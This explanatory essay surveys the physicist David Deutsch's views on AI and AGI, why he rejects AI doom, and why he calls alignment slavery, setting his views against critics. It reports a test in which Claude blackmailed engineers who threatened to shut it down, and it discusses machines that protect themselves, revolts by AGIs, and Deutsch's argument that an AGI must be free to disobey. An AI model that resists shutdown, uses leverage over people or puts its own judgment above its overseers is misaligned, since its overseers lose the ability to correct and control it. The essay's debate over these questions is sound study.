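# David Deutsch's posts on AI, AGI and AI doom

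## Who is David Deutsch, and which ideas do his posts take for granted?

David Deutsch (born 1953) is a British physicist at the University of Oxford and a founder of quantum computation, the study of computers that use quantum effects. In 1985 he published the first full treatment of a universal quantum computer. The Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm was an early demonstration of how powerful such a machine might be. General readers know him mainly for two books, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) and *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), both of which draw heavily on the ideas of the philosopher Karl Popper.

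Deutsch sometimes posts about artificial intelligence (AI) on X, as @DavidDeutschOxf. He likes AI programs and wants better ones. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close to the opposite of AI, although most people picture it as a more capable AI. He also thinks an AGI would be a person with a person's rights. He rejects AI doom, the view that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity, and he rejects calls to pause or control the technology. These opinions come from a theory of knowledge that he held long before chatbots became popular and that his posts seldom restate.

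### The account and its surviving record

Many of Deutsch's posts about AI survive only as copies or as quotations in the press, and the copies are often incomplete. upcarta's *David Deutsch*, a page where volunteers collect links to his work, has a post of 29 March 2023 that opens "Not signing", his answer to an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. The copy stops mid-sentence at "it implicitly confuses", so what he thought the letter confused is missing. Another post, of 7 September 2023, starts "I'm with @naval here" (the investor Naval Ravikant) and discusses whether "they" would take revenge after escaping. The copy doesn't include Ravikant's post, and nothing in it identifies "they". Such copies are good evidence of a post's date and opening words, but readers have to go to Deutsch's essays and interviews, where he had room to argue, to find out what he meant.

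Some of his followers make the same connection. In a June 2022 post, also preserved on upcarta, Cam Peters recommended a 2012 essay by Deutsch and traced Deutsch's lack of worry about AI risk to his view of how people create knowledge and what it means to be human. Deutsch's own writings support this reading.

### Four ideas behind the posts

Deutsch starts from Popper's account of how knowledge grows. People guess at an answer to a problem (conjecture) and then look for what is wrong with the guess (criticism), using observations as tests. Popper denied that anyone learns by collecting observations and generalising from them (induction), which is the common view. Deutsch illustrated this in 2012 with the calendar. On thousands of occasions, without exception, he had seen that the year began with the digits 19, and then one day it began with 20. Extending the pattern would have given him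 the wrong answer, but he was not surprised, because he understood how calendars work.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, turned this argument against Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs. The rule is P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), which means that the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E equals its earlier probability, multiplied by how likely E would be if H were true, and divided by how likely E was overall. Deutsch objected that the rule can adjust guesses or choose between them but cannot produce a new one. In his example, a prehistoric person watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. If the watcher has considered only two explanations, that the other person is decorating the wood or testing a blade, further observations only move probability between those two. The watcher must think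 of the other explanation, that the person is making a fire, before the rule can assign it a probability.

For Deutsch, this process produces explanatory knowledge, an account of what is there and why it behaves as it does. A prediction is only about what to expect, and it can be correct when nobody knows why. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview for a Dutch research organisation, Peter Werkhoven mentioned new antibiotics that AI had discovered. Deutsch thought the programs had matched the properties of chemicals with those of bacteria, and he did not count the result as explanatory. He also said that a human chess champion can write a book about how he or she won, but the program that beats the champion cannot, because it does not know what it has done. He gave that example in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. A chatbot will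 now write a chess book on request, so the contrast has to rest on what the program understands, which is much harder to check than whether it can produce the book.

The next idea, universality, comes from Deutsch's own field. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. The chip in a modern washing machine is one example, because manufacturers found it cheaper to program a general-purpose processor than to build special circuits. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Walker asked Deutsch why universality should make AGI possible. The argument below combines his answer with points from his 2012 essay.

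1. A universal computer can imitate, in as much detail as one likes, anything that the laws of physics allow a physical object to do.
2. A brain is a physical object.
3. Some program would therefore do whatever a brain does, thinking included.
4. Quantum computers are faster at certain tasks, but they compute no functions that an ordinary computer could not compute eventually, so the program could in principle run on ordinary hardware.

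The argument depends most on its first step, which Deutsch regards as something he proved in the 1980s with the quantum theory of computation. It is still a claim about the physical world, and it could fail if the world were different. Stephen Wolfram, who published a similar principle in 1985, made it conditional on physical systems holding only a finite density of information and passing it on at a finite rate. Some people have suggested that the brain relies on physics beyond quantum theory. Deutsch finds this implausible, as he says most researchers in his field do. The philosopher John Searle argued that comparing the mind to a computer is just another metaphor, like earlier comparisons to steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch answers that universality follows from known physics and is not a metaphor.

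If the argument works, it shows that a suitable program exists, but it doesn't help us find one. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, stressed this in the dialogue. Deutsch agreed and added that a universal machine mainly lacks knowledge, since it comes with almost none built in.

The last idea is that a person is any entity that can create explanations, whatever it is made of. In 2012 Deutsch wrote that defining people by a non-cognitive attribute such as their carbon content would be racist. An AGI is therefore a person by definition, because a program that lacked any of the cognitive abilities characteristic of people would not qualify as an AGI. This is why the word "people" matters so much in his posts. On 16 June 2021, answering a reader who thought he opposed human slavery only because slaves rebel, he wrote: "It is an abomination for one person to own another. People have rights." The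 exchange was about human beings, but under his definition what he wrote also applies to AGIs.

Deutsch also makes a stronger claim, that anything able to create explanations, whether human or AGI, could eventually understand whatever any other could. He made the case in two parts when Patel interviewed him for the podcast episode *David Deutsch*. The hardware part is that brains and computers are both universal, so they differ only in speed and memory, and people can increase their own speed and memory with the same technology that an AGI would use. The software part is that there are no concepts humans are inherently unable to grasp. The astronomer Martin Rees believes there may be, just as apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that any special-purpose part of the brain, for love or for mathematical insight, is itself a computer wired to the rest, so an artificial device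 could replace it. This reply addresses special hardware, but it does less to show that a mind able to run any program could also understand whatever the program is about.

Patel objected by citing a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults fell in the lowest band, unable to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether such people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they could. He said they lack software, meaning knowledge and interests, much as someone he knows will never speak Mandarin for lack of enough interest. Patel then brought up identical twins raised by different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that such studies leave countless things uncontrolled, and that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that twins share, perhaps in their appearance. That is possible, but he could not say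 what the trait was, and on this point his view rests much more on theory than on the data.

Patel suggested that animals might have limited creativity, in which case human creativity might have limits too. His example was a cat that climbs on a counter and jumps onto a door handle without ever having seen it done, which looked to him like a conjecture followed by an experiment. Deutsch attributed this to an extraordinarily sophisticated program in the cat's genes that copes with surroundings no cat has met before. Discussing a similar case with wolves, he said we can tell that no creativity is involved because the next animal in the same circumstances would do the same thing. Telling a story about a wolf takes far less programming than such behavior, but no wolf can do it. So for Deutsch creativity does not come in degrees, at least across species, and his sharp distinction between AI and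 AGI depends on that.

### "Creative Blocks" and its critics

In 2012, Deutsch combined these ideas in an argument about AI in "Creative Blocks", an essay for the online magazine *Aeon*. The *Guardian* ran a shorter version, and the Oxford Martin School (2012), a research institute at his university, has an abridged version on its website. The full essay is the safer guide to his views. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, reports that Deutsch seemed to miss the point in places in the *Guardian* version, but that the original showed he had understood those points well.

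Deutsch opened by claiming that the attempt to build an AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming one than Alan Turing would have been in 1950. He argued that universality guarantees AGI is possible, so the failure needed an explanation, and he blamed bad philosophy.

Deutsch reasons from how programmers ordinarily work. To write a program that converts temperatures, you first specify which outputs would be correct and then find a procedure that produces them. This method fails for a program meant to produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. If you list the acceptable explanations in advance, you have already created them yourself, and the program's output will not be new. Without such a list, you need to know how a mind arrives at explanations that nobody has specified,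 which is a question for the theory of knowledge. Deutsch therefore concludes that building an AGI is "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology". io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* passed this on to a wider public as advice to listen to the philosophers.

Deutsch thought a single idea might be all that is missing for AGI. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, he argued, so this ability must come from the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This is one of the weaker steps in the essay. A reader on LessWrong, a discussion forum focused largely on AI and Bayesian reasoning, pointed out that intelligence might need four ingredients, of which chimpanzees already have three. The genetic difference would then be small, but a programmer starting from nothing would still have to build all four.

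A member of the same forum made the most direct challenge to "no progress whatever". He replied that probabilistic graphical models, among which he included Bayesian networks and some kinds of neural network, had been a very important advance. A Bayesian network represents variables and the dependencies between them, so a program that learns a patient has a fever, for example, can work out how that changes the probability of flu. The member called this progress because he thought intelligence largely consists of learning from past experience. Neither he nor Deutsch disputed what the models could do, but Deutsch thinks that prediction is only a tiny part of thinking, and that a better way of weighing hypotheses brings nobody closer to a program that invents them.

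Others on the forum disputed the claim about invention itself. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from data, starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Because every such hypothesis is already included, nobody has to think of the right one first. The difficulty is then finding it among the others in a reasonable time, since no computer can carry out the full procedure. The member who had defended graphical models concluded that creativity is "just search" and that the remaining work is engineering. A second member replied that this was about as helpful as saying that dark matter is just physics.

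Deutsch later accepted part of the description, writing in his 2019 essay that the quest for understanding is, in the broadest sense, a search through a space of ideas too large to exhaust. But he denied that the search has a fixed objective. People revise their idea of what they are looking for as they go, and a program that scores candidates against a set target cannot do that. This narrows the dispute a good deal, but leaves open whether a system that starts with a target someone else chose could come to revise it.

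Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind today's chatbots, are neural networks that learn by predicting the next piece of a text, so the LessWrong member had at least picked a line of research that made a lot of progress. The success of LLMs has not changed Deutsch's mind. In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Deutsch said he would not want to lose ChatGPT and saw no sign of an AGI. TCS's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*, the website of a discussion programme with Oxford physicists among its organisers, lists him as the speaker for a session on the limitations of LLMs on 30 July 2026.

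## Why does he say that AI and AGI are opposites?

Deutsch thinks a better chatbot is a step in almost the opposite direction from AGI. His reason is that people build an AI to do what they ask, but an AGI, being a person, must be able to refuse and do something else. Most people who use the two terms think of AGI as more capable AI, so that each better chatbot brings it nearer.

### Obedience and the choice of problems

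A chess program's makers decide that success means winning, and they improve the program by making it win more often. If a new version sometimes abandoned the game to think about poetry, they would call that a fault and fix it. With translation programs and chatbots, too, someone else sets the aim, and a better product is one that meets it more reliably.

People pursue aims too, but they also choose and revise them. A chess champion can tire of the game and take up painting. A program that could never change its aim like this would lack an ability that people have, so Deutsch would not count it as an AGI. In his 2019 essay, he did not object to chess-playing AIs, but he thought building an AGI unable to stop playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child who could not choose what to do in life.

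Making an AI more dependable means stopping it from leaving its task. Deutsch thinks this also removes the freedom that an AGI would need, so improving an AI leads away from AGI. He calls the missing quality disobedience, and Ferriss (2023) lists "The Importance of Disobedience" among the subjects of a long interview, *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant*. A program that ignores an instruction because of a bug is not disobedient in this sense, because it has not chosen anything. Nor is a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb, because its developer trained it to refuse.

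The step from "more reliable" to "further from AGI" is the weakest part of this argument. People can be both reliable and free, like a surgeon who operates dependably but can still resign. Deutsch expects AGIs to have jobs. In *The beginning of infinity*, a 2025 podcast episode from the Swedish AI company Sana, he said that somebody could employ an AGI, which would then have the rights of a person and of an employee. So a program does not move away from AGI just by getting better at the tasks people give it. But if a program is an AGI, nobody can guarantee that it will never do anything else. Developers usually want both the skill and the guarantee, so "opposites" is a fair description of the two projects' aims, but a less reliable guide to what their methods will produce.

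This version of the argument comes from his essays and interviews rather than his posts, but one post bears on it. On 3 December 2022, Deutsch (2022) replied to an essay he largely agreed with, and wrote that the key to AGI "will have to be something well-defined yet informal". He admitted that this sounds like a contradiction, and explained that language has no accurate word for what he meant by "well-defined", because the term now means something like "axiomatically defined". The surviving copy doesn't identify the essay, though it links the post to a tweet by the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb about "verbalism".

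The post makes most sense alongside his argument that nobody can list an AGI's correct outputs in advance. A programmer still needs to know exactly what to build, so Deutsch seems to want a precise explanation of how a mind creates ideas, without a specification of the ideas it will create. He said much the same when Joel Hellermark, Sana's founder, asked him what would be a sign that AGI was coming. Deutsch answered that the sign would be a published theory, not something in a machine. The theory would explain what characterises an AGI and why any program with that property would be one.

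A theory may well be the best way to get there, but it can't be strictly necessary, since evolution produced people without one.

### His opinion of language models

Deutsch complained on the same podcast that people think he is "down on LLMs" because he keeps saying that an LLM is nothing like an AGI. About nine minutes into the recording, he estimated that he now writes maybe twice as fast as he did before LLMs. He thought they were "going in a great direction" and hoped they would go further, but he said this was not the direction of AGI and was "almost the opposite". Sana published the recording with a machine-made transcript.

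Deutsch also distinguished AI from AGI when Hellermark suggested that millions of copies of an AGI, each building on the others' ideas, would radically speed up discovery. He said that AI, if people use it sanely, will greatly increase the rate of progress, as printing, computers and the internet did. AGIs would help as additional people do. He thinks that would be good, but that the world already has billions of people and wastes most of their creativity.

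In December 2025 he told Angus Colwell of the *Spectator* that existing LLMs are not the way to achieve AGI and that the AI community was "kind of hyping" it. He accepted that LLMs can appear human-like, but said that people also anthropomorphise their pets, and that doesn't make the pets' thinking human-like.

Gustav Söderström, the co-president of Spotify, pressed Deutsch on this resemblance during the Sana recording. He argued that engineers roughly copied the biological neuron and got a machine whose output many people cannot tell from a human's. Either the machine does what we do, or its makers happened to find another way to get the same results. Söderström said we should prefer the first explanation, by Occam's razor, because it is simpler.

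Deutsch denied that the results are the same. Much of what people do creates no knowledge, he said, and a machine can match all of that without being creative. Adding 357 to 753 in his head is "mindless" because the objective is well defined. Most of life has no such objective. A gardener, for example, has no fixed idea of what the garden should be and works it out by conjecture while gardening. His universality argument implies that the gardener and an LLM differ only in their programs.

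The gardener is a good example of what Deutsch means, but it doesn't quite answer Söderström, because an LLM working on a long piece of writing also changes its plan as it goes. Deutsch would have to show that the gardener does something different, but he says nobody yet understands, even in principle, the kind of program an AGI would be.

### Why he distrusts tests of behaviour

Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 is the best-known proposal for recognising a thinking machine. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Deutsch has criticised the usual reading of the game for years, and Tanett (2023), in *AGI (with David Deutsch)*, lists "why the Turing Test is not a test" among the subjects of their podcast conversation. Deutsch told Söderström that something that isn't an AGI could pass and that an AGI could fail. He also said Turing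 meant the game as an "intuition pump", a story to show people who thought AGI impossible that their view was inconsistent. That account of Turing's intention is debatable, because Turing offered the game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think.

His main objection, which doesn't depend on what Turing intended, is that observers cannot gauge how much of the knowledge in a program's output the program created and how much was already in its input. *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, by onepercentrule, summarises this argument from the 2011 book. Suppose two programs print the same new-looking proof, but one worked it out and the other had a copy in its memory. A judge who sees only the proof cannot tell which program worked it out. Setting a harder problem doesn't help if somebody has already stored the answer.

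The same book contains a thought experiment that avoids this difficulty by controlling the input. A researcher uses random numbers to evolve a program that makes a robot walk. Deutsch expected such a program to make no progress unless some of the programmer's own ingenuity had slipped in. According to onepercentrule, he conceded that success would upset his assumptions about how hard it is to reproduce intelligence. So he accepts that an experiment could count against him, provided the researcher tracks where the knowledge came from.

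His 2019 essay added a different problem, which is how to test for disobedience. He imagined disobedience as a compulsory school subject with an exam at the end of term. A pupil who disobeys in order to pass is still obeying the school, and a program that refuses its tasks because its developer rewards refusal is still doing a task the developer set.

These arguments are good reasons not to rely on output alone. They are less convincing as reasons to give up on evidence from behaviour, which people also use to judge one another. Programs are in one respect easier to study than people, because developers can keep the training data, the instructions and a record of the intermediate steps. An investigator with access to all this could often tell whether a proof was in the input, but it would be much harder to tell whether the program had created the ideas behind the proof or had combined pieces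 already in the input.

### The exchange with Sam Altman

In September 2025 Deutsch appeared to accept a test after all. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer on the 24th to collect an award. According to Telecomlive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*, Mathias Döpfner of Axel Springer asked Altman on stage about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch, its author, live from Oxford.

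Picking up on Deutsch's mention of Einstein and general relativity, Altman asked him to imagine that in a few years a model called GPT-8 "figured out quantum gravity", the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. Windows Central quotes Altman's conditions nearly in full. The model would really have solved the problem, and it could tell "its story of how it did it", including the problems it had been thinking about and "why it decided to work on that", but it would still look like the output of a language model. Altman asked whether that would be enough to convince Deutsch. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes."

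Much of the coverage reduced the test to solving quantum gravity and explaining the reasoning, leaving out the condition closest to Deutsch's own view, that the model decide to work on the problem. A model that solved quantum gravity because a physicist told it to would not meet Altman's terms. Windows Central objected that success in physics wouldn't make GPT-8 a master of other subjects. That objection doesn't apply to AGI as Deutsch defines it, which is the ability to create explanations rather than a wide range of skills. People have that ability even though they are ignorant of most subjects.

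The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes a written answer in which Deutsch asks how we know that people are general intelligences and replies, "By telling their story." He says human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", rather than mechanically turning motivations into actions or "prompts into output". The answer may have been a post on X, but The Decoder doesn't give the source.

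This is mostly consistent with Deutsch's distrust of tests. Altman asked what would convince him, and as a follower of Popper, he would judge that by which explanation of the events survives criticism, not by a score. If GPT-8 had found its own way to the problem and solved it, the idea that it was only carrying out instructions would be hard to defend.

But a story is also output, and LLMs write fluent accounts of motives. A model told to work on quantum gravity could write a moving account of why it had always wanted to. The story would have to be true as well as convincing, and to check that, someone would have to look at the model's instructions and records, as with the stored proof.

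### Patel's objection and discoveries in mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote an essay against Deutsch's view, *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, and argued with him in an interview in January 2022. Patel asked about a hypothetical program with great power and a narrow goal, such as a neural network trained on financial history and told to make a trillion dollars on the stock market. He said it wouldn't be an AGI, but it would seem to show that AI was making progress. Deutsch replied that the valuable thing would be the programmer's idea of how to find trades that everyone else had missed. He compared this to the invention of the paperclip, which could also make its inventor rich without anyone crediting the paperclip itself.

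Patel answered that this suits the hand-built chess engines of the 1990s better than AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that started from an almost blank network and learned by playing against itself. He argued that if such a network found the right trades, surely the AI would have worked them out. Deutsch replied that this was possible in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge. He gave the example of the idea that a smartphone would be good to have, when most people thought it wouldn't work. He said, "An AGI could have that idea, but no AI could."

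This was a larger concession than it seemed, because AlphaZero's programmers supplied the rules and the definition of winning but not the strategies, and they could not have beaten it themselves. If a program can find strategies that nobody gave it, the paperclip is a poor comparison. Deutsch still has his point about aims, which is that nobody had defined a game in which inventing the smartphone was the winning move.

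Mathematics is a harder case. According to the introduction to *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, an article by the sociologist of science Harry Collins, OpenAI reported that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and many mathematicians criticised the claim. Whether or not that claim is correct, suppose that a model solves a famous open problem without a human supplying the main ideas.

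This would be very hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs create no new knowledge. The training data can't have contained a solution that specialists had failed to find for decades. Even if the solution remixes known techniques, so does much of human mathematics.

Such a result would also differ from the antibiotics that Deutsch declined to count as explanatory in 2022, because a proof gives reasons why its conclusion is true, which looks a lot like an explanation.

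Deutsch could still ask who chose the problem. Mathematicians posed the Navier–Stokes problem long before LLMs existed, and settled exactly what would count as a solution. In this respect it resembles chess more than gardening. Collins similarly accepts that computers can make discoveries, including some that humans cannot, in a closed space with clean data or fixed rules. BACON, a 1980s program, was said to have rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but Collins thinks it found a pattern in data that already fitted them. Frontier science, he argues, also needs a community that can invent language for problems nobody foresaw. This argument is Collins's, but both he and Deutsch would deny that success on a well-defined problem carries over to science as a whole.

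Asking who chose the problem is also a limited test. Doctoral students often work on a problem their supervisor picked, and nobody concludes that they couldn't have picked one themselves. Solving a hard problem also involves choosing smaller ones, such as which special case to try first or which intermediate result would help. Deutsch could reply that a fixed final goal governs all these choices, but the same is true of a mathematician who spends ten years on one famous conjecture.

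Companies also train their models to stay on task, so if a model never proposes its own research, the cause may be that training rather than a limit on what such programs can do. Deutsch might say that this is his point about obedience. Better evidence would be a model that dropped its assigned problem for one it found more interesting, with records from which we could confirm that nobody had prompted it to.

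## Why does he think that AGIs would not doom humanity?

According to the host of *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, an audio interview, Deutsch thinks AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans. He does not claim they would be harmless, and humans do start wars, but his view rules out the usual doom scenario, in which a machine far beyond our understanding pursues a pointless goal until everyone is dead.

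Deutsch rejects the idea that AGIs would doom humanity for three reasons. He thinks people could understand any thought an AGI could have. He thinks an AGI could criticise its own goals, and so would not stay fixed on a foolish one. And he thinks nobody can put a meaningful probability on doom, because the outcome depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet. His posts only touch on this reasoning, which he sets out mainly in his 2011 book and in interviews.

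### Could an AGI outthink everyone?

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch answered the writer Vernor Vinge, who expected superhuman minds to follow soon after the first AGI and to end the human era. Deutsch replied that humans are already universal, so there can be no superhuman minds, only machinery that lets the same kind of thinking run faster and with more memory. He expected people to get those advantages too, eventually through add-ons for the brain. "In every important sense," he concluded, humans and AIs "will never be other than equal." (He was still using "AIs" for what he now calls AGIs.)

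In *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) told a reader of his blog that Deutsch was "just confused" about this. He argued that people have plenty of shortcomings now, and that whatever they could eventually understand, an army of robots could kill them first. By Deutsch's reasoning, he said, he could not lose a chess game to Magnus Carlsen, since he too is a universal explainer. The reader answered that Deutsch had never said universal explainers couldn't be wiped out.

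The reader was right about that, but universality then offers much less protection than the word "equal" suggests. Häggström could in principle understand every move Carlsen makes, and Carlsen would still win. Liron Shapira made the same point to another guest on his podcast, Doom Debates, in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*. He accepted that humans are universal, but said that better thinkers could still crush us "like ants".

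Deutsch's answer has to be that people would keep up by improving their own hardware. Patel doubted in their interview that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. An AGI could move to a faster computer as soon as someone bought one, but a brain implant needs surgery and years of trials. In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Deutsch called runaway self-improvement one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario, because better hardware requires science, and experiments take time no matter how fast the experimenter thinks. Slow experiments would delay implants too, but they would be less of an obstacle to an AGI improving its own program, because it could do many of the experiments inside a computer.

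### One fast mind or 1,000 people

The reader on Häggström's blog quoted a passage from curi.us, the website of Elliot Temple, who defends the ideas of Popper and Deutsch. According to the passage, an AGI with a processor 1,000 times as powerful as a brain would be "very roughly as good as having 1000 people" on the job. Deutsch didn't write this, but it fits his claim that better hardware adds only speed and memory.

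An AGI running 1,000 times faster than a brain would do 1,000 years' thinking in a year, as much as 1,000 people would do between them in that time. This comparison makes such an AGI seem much less godlike, because the world already has about eight million groups of 1,000 people. It also suggests that a team of humans could check the AGI's ideas, given enough time.

But equal totals can produce different results, because some work can't be shared out when each step depends on the one before. Suppose that 5 per cent of a project must be done in sequence, and that people can divide the rest perfectly. By Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, 1,000 people would finish about 20 times sooner than one person (1/(0.05 + 0.95/1,000)), while the AGI would finish 1,000 times sooner.

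Experiments reduce the AGI's speed advantage. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for a clinical trial, the AGI finishes only about twice as fast as one person. A group of 1,000 people would also have 1,000 different upbringings and would probably catch more of one another's mistakes, which ought to matter to Deutsch as a follower of Popper.

Even Deutsch's admirers disagree about how much thinking speed matters. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* includes part of a discussion between Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who host the podcast Increments. Masrani said that a person with a supercomputer is basically the same as the AGI people fear, since both must wait for the physical world. Chugg replied that people still do most of their creative thinking in their heads, at "the speed of meat". He asked Masrani to imagine a second Earth where everyone had a fast silicon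 brain, and Masrani agreed that the two societies would soon look very different.

The comparison also leaves out copying. Raising and training a physicist takes more than twenty years, but anyone with enough computers could copy an AGI in the time it takes to copy a file. A thousand copies, each running 1,000 times faster than a brain, would equal a million people by Temple's reckoning. In his 2012 essay, Deutsch asked whether such copies would be one person or many, and how many votes they would get.

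Copies of an AGI would also find it easier to work together than people do, because they would start with the same memories and aims. A thousand people have different aims and spend much of their time explaining things to one another, and any of them might warn the police if the group were planning something terrible. Deutsch could reply that the copies would be separate people and would begin to disagree as their experiences diverged. That seems likely, but nobody knows how long it would take.

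### Machines that are not people

A system can also be dangerous without being a person. Ali Afroz, a reader of Deep Dish, pointed out that it doesn't matter whether an AI has goals of its own if it behaves as though it did. Another reader added that a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would still protect itself, because surviving would let it make more of them.

Deutsch regards the dangers of AI as ordinary engineering problems. Walker cited an estimate by the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that the world had roughly 300 AI researchers for every one working on AGI safety, and asked whether that was the right ratio. Deutsch said an AGI safety researcher today is like a starship safety researcher, because nobody knows what technology starships will use. He said AI safety is a different and "much more boring" subject. With driverless cars, for example, there is a political debate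 about whether they should kill ten or a hundred times fewer people than human drivers, and then engineers meet the standard. He added that no technology is completely safe, and that a steam locomotive killed a member of parliament on the first day the public saw one.

Engineers made railways safer by learning from accidents like that one. But people who fear doom worry about an accident that would leave nobody to learn from it, so the locomotive example doesn't address their concern.

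The comparison with cars also assumes that an AI will do what its makers designed it to do, but in 2026 testers still found that language models sometimes acted against their instructions. Deutsch needn't call this disobedience, because a model that breaks a rule while pursuing someone else's task has not chosen its own problem. But it means that developers are still trying to make models obedient, and safety depends on how the models they have already built behave. Deep Dish dismissed a well-known test in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed engineers who threatened to shut it down, saying the researchers had prompted it to play-act. Perhaps they had, but a model with access to real email accounts could do harm by play-acting.

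### Would an AGI keep a foolish goal?

The story of the paperclip machine relies on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Deutsch rejects the thesis for minds that can create explanations. Pinker thinks the paperclip story is preposterous, but in their dialogue he cited the philosopher David Hume to defend the idea behind it, that goals are separate from intelligence. He asked why a powerful computer couldn't be our slave forever and be happy about it.

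Deutsch said he wouldn't call an obedient machine general, because a creative machine can't be obedient. He asked Pinker to imagine people in 1900 who wanted to know how to produce as much electricity as they liked by 2000. None of them would have guessed that the answer lay in the properties of the uranium atom. If they had built a machine that couldn't think about uranium, it would never have invented nuclear power.

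Pinker accepted that the machine would need unrestricted knowledge, but asked why it would need unrestricted goals. A thermostat, for example, has a goal it can't question. Deutsch replied that a creative system always has to deal with conflicting goals. In 1900 it would have had to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and to do so it would have needed values it could change.

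This isn't a very good example, because steam and solar energy are means. A machine that wanted only the cheapest electricity could choose between them on cost without questioning that goal. Deutsch's argument works better for vague goals, and most real goals are vague. "Plenty of electricity" doesn't specify how much smoke or how many miners' deaths to accept, and a machine unable to think about such things would do the job badly. That is a good reason to expect an AGI to revise its goals, but the revised goals might be no better for us.

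Deutsch thinks AGIs would tend to be moral, because he believes that moral claims can be objectively true or false and that we discover which by conjecture and criticism. In a post on 7 December 2020 he wrote that a theory telling people to enslave others is "false". Roko Mijic, a writer long active in LessWrong's debates about AI, asked how an impartial alien that had never met another mind would work that out. Deutsch answered the next day that the alien might start by guessing that, to help knowledge grow, it should deal with the new minds by the same "traditions of criticism and consent" it already followed in its own thinking. So a mind that makes progress by correcting its errors has a reason to value other minds, which can spot errors it missed. This is a good reason to cooperate with useful critics, but it might not protect people whom an AGI found too slow to be useful, or whom it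 could replace with copies of itself.

An AGI could also understand our morality perfectly and not care about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, often illustrates this with evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave as many descendants as possible, and people know this but use contraception anyway. The example partly supports Deutsch, since it shows that creatures able to explain things can abandon the goals their origins gave them. But it also suggests that the goals an AGI adopts instead might not be ones its makers would want.

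According to Deep Dish, Deutsch's reply to Hume is that facts can't prove a moral rule but can damage the explanations behind it. If a slave had written a bestselling book, that would not have logically refuted the claim that providence intended black people for slavery, but it would have made the usual explanations of slavery much harder to believe. Lance Bush, who lectures in psychology at Cornell, was not persuaded that such criticism must bring everyone to the same values, and asked what explanations would make people converge on a favourite colour. Morality probably has more to do with facts than favourite colours do, but Deutsch's argument depends on nearly all capable minds converging, and human history is weak evidence for that. People have had thousands of years to improve their morals and, as Deep Dish points out, they still run factory farms.

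### Why he calls alignment slavery

If an AGI is a person, it matters how its makers try to control it. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked Deutsch in April 2021 what we should worry about, Deutsch said that people would enslave AGIs. He imagined programmers adding code to block dangerous thoughts, such as how many paperclips the AGI could make today. He said this would make the AGI much less creative, but leave its remaining creativity as dangerous as before and give it a good moral reason to rebel. He repeated the warning to Pinker, calling a slave revolt the most plausible way for an AGI to bring about doom, though he guessed that people would avoid the mistake.

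Deutsch told Cowen that rebellions turn out badly when the slaves are potentially more powerful than their masters. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that humans and AGIs will be equal in every important sense. If AGIs could be powerful enough to win a revolt, they could also win a war they started for a worse reason.

His alternative is to bring up an AGI as a member of society. In the dialogue with Pinker, he said that creating one without giving it the means to join us as a person would be a crime against both the AGI and humanity. He wanted laws, including those on education, changed before anyone made an AGI. He admitted that no method of upbringing is foolproof, but thought at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society. He said the makers of the first AGI could do even better, because they would know they were doing something new and would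 not want their own society destroyed.

One in 100 million would be about 80 people in the world today, so he can't be counting ordinary murderers. In any case, the figure is about human children, who are born with a capacity for sympathy that an AGI might lack, and who can't copy themselves.

Häggström objected to the comparison with slavery, arguing that if giving an AGI our values enslaves it, then bringing up children to share those values enslaves them too. His reader said that the wrong is denying freedom of thought, to AGIs or to children. The two cases do differ, because a child can grow up to reject what their parents taught, while Deutsch's imaginary programmers want to make rejection impossible. But children don't choose the temperament they are born with, and nobody calls that slavery. Deutsch has a strong case against blocking a person's thoughts, but a weaker one against developers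 who choose the character an AGI starts with and leave it free to change.

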